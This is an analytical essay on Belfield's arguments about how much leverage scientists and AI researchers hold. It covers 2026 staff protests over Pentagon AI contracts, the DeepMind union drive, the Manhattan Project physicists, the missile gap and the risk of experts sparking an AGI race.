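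Publicity still had some effect. In response to OpenAI's deal, staff protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal received less attention, and Bullock thought its terms looked more permissive. This roughly fits Belfield's point about consumer-facing companies.

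But the five factors concern workers and managers, and in 2026 the government was also putting pressure on companies. Google had lost a contract and some goodwill by leaving Maven. After what happened to Anthropic, refusing the Pentagon could plausibly have endangered much more of Google's business. Google's staff might have had as much bargaining power as in 2018 and still lost, because managers had more to fear from the Pentagon. Competitors' willingness to do the work also made refusal look less useful and more expensive. A single comparison can't show how much each of these things mattered, but leaving out the Pentagon's threat would probably put too much of the blame on a weaker workforce.

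Anthropic's case also shows the limit of the veto model. A company has far more authority than any group of employees, but when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon found other suppliers.

### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff have tried to fix the weakness that Belfield identified in 2020, the lack of a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would give them the right to bargain collectively. Only existing members voted, so the result is a poor guide to what other staff think. The members want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

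Management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service. The talks left staff feeling that management wasn't taking them seriously. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot, as WIRED reported and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarised. About 1,000 staff would be covered, and organisers expect a vote in the coming months.

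Winning recognition became easier in April 2026. A union now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, whereas previously at least 40% of the whole workforce in question also had to support it, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). It is less clear what a recognised union could do. Under the Committee's guidance, statutory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's management argues that staff could therefore not bargain over which contracts the company accepts, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). The law seems to support management. A recognised union could still ask for a right of refusal, and would be better placed to organise people who wanted one, but Google would not have to negotiate about it.

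The clearest concession so far has come from a resignation. Liguori publicised a clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. Breese reports that in early November a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised Google. Google also planned to ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). This makes it less risky to leave and speak out, but the military contract is unchanged.

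### Are AI researchers still hard to replace?

The organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. People in the industry disagree about how replaceable researchers already are. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan said that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry, which made internal protest harder to mount. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need people to maintain them continuously, so their makers could not withstand a strike. Both could be right, because if one engineer can maintain what five used to, a strike by the whole staff would still disrupt the work, but one engineer's threat to resign would put much less pressure on the company.

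Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing staff and has had no layoffs in years. Her newsletter is sympathetic to the union, and people who want colleagues to join have a reason to stress their own strength. Still, companies pay very large sums for some researchers. Noam Shazeer had left Google to found a chatbot company, and in 2024 Google brought him back through a deal to license that company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 he was leaving again.

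Prices like that are consistent with Turner's guess that a handful of people matter more than a hundred engineers. If he is right, a few senior researchers now hold most of the leverage that comes from scarcity, and a protest depends on whether they agree with it and will risk their positions. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, though a private threat could also have failed. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes Dean's departure from Google in August, when Hassabis also moved from chief executive to chairman. No public evidence shows that Dean left because of the contract, and a departure over three months after the signing, with no stated link to it, could not have worked as a threat.

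### Did reluctant researchers slow autonomous weapons?

In his 2022 essay, Belfield claimed that AI researchers' reluctance had slowed American work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). He cited a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, published in 2021, of people who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. Most respondents opposed researchers working on such weapons, while fewer objected to other military uses such as logistics.

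The survey is good evidence that researchers were reluctant, but it can't show that their reluctance slowed a weapons programme. That would take an example of a project that couldn't hire the people it needed, or a comparison with a country whose researchers were more willing. Arms companies employ their own engineers, and many of the researchers who object would never have applied to work there. The technology was also a constraint. Even in 2026, the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan said that large language models were too slow and too big to run inside something like a drone.

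Google's history supports a more modest claim. Maven made the company wary of defence work for years and made some officials wary of Google, which probably delayed the Pentagon's access to one of the best AI laboratories. But Maven analysed footage for human operators, so even this delay affected military AI in general rather than autonomous weapons in particular. By May 2026 most of the large American developers had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

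### The physicists' weaker position

Belfield did not apply the five factors to nuclear scientists, but doing so suggests that physicists on the Manhattan Project had much less bargaining power than AI researchers, although they were in some ways even harder to replace. Very few people understood the subject, but the American government paid for all the work and was the only customer. There were no consumers to boycott it, and no rival company could offer a physicist the same research on better terms. Many of the technicians at Los Alamos were soldiers, who couldn't resign.

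Secrecy also weakened exit and voice. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but the public heard nothing about it at the time. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Google's staff could at least publish their letter, but the Chicago scientists sent their petition through official channels, and it never reached Truman.

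Physicists gained more freedom after the Second World War, when universities competed to hire them. Hans Bethe used that freedom in 1949 to decline full-time work on the hydrogen bomb. As at Google, refusal had limited effect because others were willing to do the work, and Edward Teller and others continued without him. Bethe joined the effort after the outbreak of the Korean War changed his mind.

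Classified contracts make AI researchers' situation somewhat more like that of the wartime physicists, because staff can't find out how the armed forces use their models. Researchers can still leave for another company, which the physicists could not. But OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all accepted terms from the Pentagon similar to Google's, so a researcher who leaves Google over those terms would find similar ones there.

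## Belfield's warning that scientists can start a race by mistake

Belfield's 2020 paper is mostly about researchers trying to stop or redirect a technology, while his 2022 essay is about researchers who speed one up because they fear that someone worse will build it first. He argues that experts believed a hostile dictatorship was ahead of the United States in building a decisive weapon, urged the government to start a crash programme, which he calls a sprint, and then worked on it. Because their belief was false, the sprint deterred nobody and only brought the weapon into the world sooner. He warns that AI experts could do the same if they come to believe that China might be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

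Belfield's two main cases are the atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. There is good evidence that the experts in both cases were wrong about the enemy, but weaker evidence that their advocacy caused the sprint or brought the weapon forward by as much as he suggests.

### The atomic bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee, then approved a serious atomic programme in October 1941. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP in 1944.

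By then Germany had dropped out. Belfield and Ruhl wrote in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that Hitler decided against a sprint in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen* (2016) that German officials understood the basic physics but didn't think a bomb was worth the risk and expense. In 1942, he notes, the army's ordnance office correctly estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Wellerstein thinks the American decision to build a bomb was the anomaly, and he considers the idea of a close race a popular error.

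It is less clear that Einstein and Szilard started the American programme. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) argues that their letter may have made little difference. By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible but unlikely to come soon. The real push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell them. In late 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the work away from the Uranium Committee and sped it up. The Nuclear Museum, however, calls the letter vital because it led to the first official committee.

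If Wellerstein is right, Belfield's example is wrong, but his general point still holds because the MAUD Committee was also a group of scientists urging a government to act. However, its members changed American minds with a better technical estimate of whether a bomb could be built. That estimate was correct, and the mistake was about Germany.

Belfield also suggested that the scientists had brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. He reasoned that the United States would have found the cost of building it hard to justify in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only because it had spies in the Manhattan Project. A ten-year delay would have put the first bomb after Stalin's death in March 1953, when Belfield thinks international control might have had a better chance.

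Some delay is very plausible. Wellerstein notes that no country has since gone from deciding to build a bomb to having one as quickly as the United States did, and that a slip of a few months would have left it with no bomb to use in the war. But this supports a delay beyond 1945, not one lasting until 1955. Once physicists had discovered fission, several governments knew that a bomb might be possible, and the Cold War could have given any of them a reason to pay for one. The hope about Stalin's successors is speculative, and it depends on a guess about the length of the delay, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

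### Did the scientists call it their greatest mistake?

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, Belfield and Ruhl said that Einstein and Szilard both later described their involvement as the greatest mistake of their lives. For Einstein this is close to the truth. Linus Pauling wrote in his diary that Einstein told him in 1954 that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life, though Einstein added that the danger of a German bomb partly justified it. The Bulletin's *Virtual Tour* also quotes Einstein as saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

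The claim of regret looks wrong, or at least unproven, in Szilard's case. He called the day of the first chain reaction, in December 1942, a black day for mankind, and he spent much of his later life campaigning for disarmament. But he could dread the weapon without regretting his work on it. The Nuclear Museum describes him as seeing the bomb as a necessary evil. In a 1962 interview, *Thinking Ahead with Leo Szilard*, he described the early work with some satisfaction and was glad that he and his colleagues had solved the main problems before the Manhattan Project could organise them. The closest thing to a statement of regret comes from Einstein, whom Vice's *Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt* quotes as saying that neither he nor Szilard would have taken part had they known that the fear was unjustified.

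### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November a panel of experts gave Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. That many missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

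Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, joined RAND in this period and worked on preventing such an attack. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's generous pension because they didn't expect to live to collect it. Belfield had heard people who work on AI risk say the same thing about their own pensions. He also recognised the RAND analysts' long hours, blunt arguments and sense that they knew of a danger outsiders had missed.

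In 1961 a new intelligence estimate showed that there was no missile gap. Ellsberg wrote in his 2017 memoir that the estimate counted four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The since-declassified version, dated that September, gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far fewer than several hundred. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union had passed up its only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and that its leaders therefore probably weren't planning to conquer the world.

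Belfield estimated that the false alarm brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. This can't be right for development, because his own timeline lists a failed American ICBM test in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report, and a successful one in November 1958. Engineers had clearly been working on the missile for years before anyone spoke of a missile gap. The scare could still have led the United States to build more missiles and deploy them faster, which is the more defensible claim.

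Correcting the mistake also carried risks. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that let the Soviet government know the Americans had seen through the bluff. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

### Checking that there is a race

Belfield's first lesson for AI experts is that they should be highly confident a rival is sprinting before they promote or join a sprint. He suggested checking whether top researchers have stopped publishing, where large computing clusters are, and how much governments spend. But he and Ruhl cited the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake. A leader who wanted to bluff as Khrushchev did might need only a misleading demonstration.

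The lesson is hard to reconcile with what Belfield says about the physicists. He thought they were arguably right, given what they knew, to promote and join the project, and in the Bulletin article he and Ruhl called them "surely right". But in 1939 the physicists feared that Germany might be sprinting without being highly confident that it was, because they had very little intelligence about its work. If Szilard had followed Belfield's rule, he wouldn't have sought Einstein's help.

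Whether Belfield's rule makes sense depends on which error is worse. If failing to sprint against a real rival would be nine times as bad as sprinting against an imaginary one, a sprint is worth it once the chance of a real rival passes 10%. If the needless sprint would be nine times as bad, the chance has to pass 90%. A refugee from the Nazis could reasonably think the first case applied, since he feared a Nazi monopoly on the bomb much more than a wasted American programme. Belfield's rule fits the second case. He could defend it by saying that a rushed AGI might be catastrophic for everyone, including the country that built it. But that defence depends on a view about how dangerous AGI is, which can't be drawn from the history of the bomb.

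### Secrecy, Rotblat and the petition

The second lesson is to be careful when officials insist on secrecy, because secrecy can protect a false belief. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's numbers, but officials sidelined them, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. Ellsberg came to think that his security clearances had misled him. He and his colleagues trusted the secret estimates partly because they were secret.

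The Manhattan Project is another example. British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but they made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, and few people accepted what they did say.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left when he concluded that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Belfield quotes Ellsberg's version, in which officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him revealing his reasons. *Rotblat Account*, his own recollection, describes different pressure. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief produced a thick file of accusations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but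 still told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Officials also kept Szilard's petition from Truman. By July 1945 Szilard didn't expect to stop the bombing. He explained in a recording in UC San Diego Library's *Special event commemorating the life and work of physicist Leo Szilard* (1985) that he wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds.

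Scientists also imposed secrecy on themselves. Szilard said in the 1962 interview that he had "invented secrecy". In 1939 he proposed that physicists in Britain, France and the United States stop publishing on chain reactions to avoid helping Germany, but the plan failed when Frédéric Joliot published in Paris. An AI researcher who wants to slow a rival faces the same conflict, because hiding results may keep them from the rival but also makes it harder for anyone to check who is ahead.

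### Did the scientists give up their power?

Belfield's third lesson is that scientists have a lot of power and shouldn't give it up easily. A reader of the essay objected that the physicists had kept their power and used it very effectively, but for the wrong goal, because they were mistaken about Germany.

Belfield replied that he had two moments in mind. The first is before a sprint begins, when experts may decide it is inevitable and promote it in the hope of shaping it, although refusing might have prevented it. The second is after it has begun, when they can leave if the reason for it disappears. He thought scientists had given in too easily in 1945, and again after 1949, when Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and others opposed the hydrogen bomb, lost the argument and went on working for the programme.

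This is a reasonable clarification, but the reader was right about 1939. Szilard's problem then was a lack of information, which holding on to his power more firmly wouldn't have solved. The third lesson mainly helps someone who has already discovered that there is no race.

Even then, few people may act on it. Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, though another reader pointed out that they knew the same things he had relied on. The war in Europe was ending, and if the Americans had needed so long to build a bomb, the Germans were unlikely to have built one first. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, the fear of a German bomb had been fading since the war turned in 1943.

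Rotblat had asked some of the other Manhattan Project scientists why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it. None of these motives depended on Germany, so better intelligence about Germany wouldn't have removed them.

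Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. He gave the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which built up a large bureaucracy with a stake in its growth. This makes his first lesson more important. It also means that an expert who joins a project planning to leave if the race proves imaginary should doubt that they would actually leave.

### What two cases can show

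Belfield chose two cases in which Americans overestimated an enemy. He mentioned others, including the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when the United States built more than 2,500 bombers to counter a Soviet force that had only 30 of its new long-range M-4s in 1956. But he also acknowledged underestimates. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

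When a reader complained that these counterexamples hadn't affected the conclusions, Belfield conceded that the essay would be inadequate as evidence of a general pattern. He had wanted to give machine-learning researchers two memorable stories, so that someone in a future panic might stop and ask whether the race was real. That aim is sensible, but the stories don't give anyone a reason to assume that the next warning is false.

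Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often say the two technologies are too different because AI is a general-purpose technology made largely of software, private companies dominate its development, and people don't agree on its risks as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy don't require close similarity. Researchers can use nuclear history to find concepts, identify mistakes to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But it can't show what would have happened otherwise, and each event happened only once.

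Belfield's warning that experts can frighten themselves into a race passes this test easily, because it depends on how people behave under fear and secrecy, not on the physics of uranium. His claim that an AGI sprint may not happen without the advocacy of top scientists needs a much closer similarity between the two cases. It assumes that someone has to persuade a government to pay, as in 1941, when no company was going to build an atomic bomb for profit.

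### The AGI gap and the commercial race

Belfield put the cost of an AGI sprint at 0.4% of US GDP a year, or about $84 billion. The Manhattan Project took the same share of GDP at its peak. The dollar figure implies a GDP of $21 trillion. GDP is now above $30 trillion, so 0.4% would be more than $120 billion.

Companies have passed this level of spending without a national project. In 2024 Belfield cited press reports of plans for a single computing cluster costing $100 billion. By 2026 the largest American technology companies were together spending several times his threshold each year, mostly on data centres for AI. They expect to make money from it, and did not need a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt to persuade them.

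Scientists' advocacy may still have mattered earlier, when researchers persuaded investors, rather than a president, that AGI was possible and that the wrong people might build it first. OpenAI's founding is the obvious example. But once several companies are competing for customers, a researcher who declines to promote the race has little effect on it. Advocacy could still bring in government money, weaken safety rules or justify secrecy, and Belfield's warning probably now applies best to these decisions.

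Another problem is his definition of an AGI gap, which he imagines experts perceiving when they think a rival has more than a 10% chance to build AGI first. A country can be clearly ahead and still face such a rival, so evidence of an American lead doesn't show that fear of a gap is baseless.

Belfield and Ruhl had good evidence of an American lead in 2022. The United States and its allies dominated advanced chip production, and more than 85% of Chinese PhD students in the United States stayed there after graduating. In 2026 the best Chinese models are still behind the best American ones, and Chinese developers have much less computing power. But the models are only months apart, and Chinese companies are plainly trying to catch up, whereas Germany had no comparable programme in 1943. Someone who says that China is ahead is probably making the mistake Belfield described, but it is accurate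 to say that China is competing.

### An American-led project with allies

In his 2024 paper, Belfield explored a project in which the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would jointly train the most advanced models, including AGI, without China. This sounds like the sprint he had warned against two years earlier, and people had asked him whether the United States should include its allies when it does "a Manhattan Project for AI".

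He was comparing the project with a race between companies and a purely American programme, and he presented it as a contribution to a debate rather than a settled recommendation. He ranked it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. If it gradually absorbed the companies' projects, as he proposed, it could replace several competing efforts with one, which would be consistent with the 2022 essay. If the companies carried on alongside it, the project would add another competitor and might well convince China that it was in a race.

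To provide some protection, Belfield proposed that governments start with a pilot and decide whether to continue at each new generation of chips, roughly every one or two years. But by his own account, sprints are very hard to stop. A project with partners, contracts and a large workforce would give many people reasons to approve the next stage.

He also recognised that secrecy had contributed to the false belief in a missile gap, and suggested strong internal protections for whistleblowers, oversight by Congress and the courts, and a culture of internal debate like RAND's in the 1950s. The last suggestion is odd, because that was where Ellsberg and his colleagues worked so hard on the nonexistent gap. They argued bluntly about everything, but relied on the same false intelligence. A project with the same culture would also need people who could see the raw evidence about China and had nothing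 to lose by disputing it.

The main safety argument for the project is that a clear lead over China would reduce the pressure to rush, leaving time to test the models properly. A lead would have this effect only if the people in charge knew they were ahead and were willing to slow down. The United States had ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union in 1961, by Ellsberg's count, but Belfield pointed out that it didn't slow down when it learned this.
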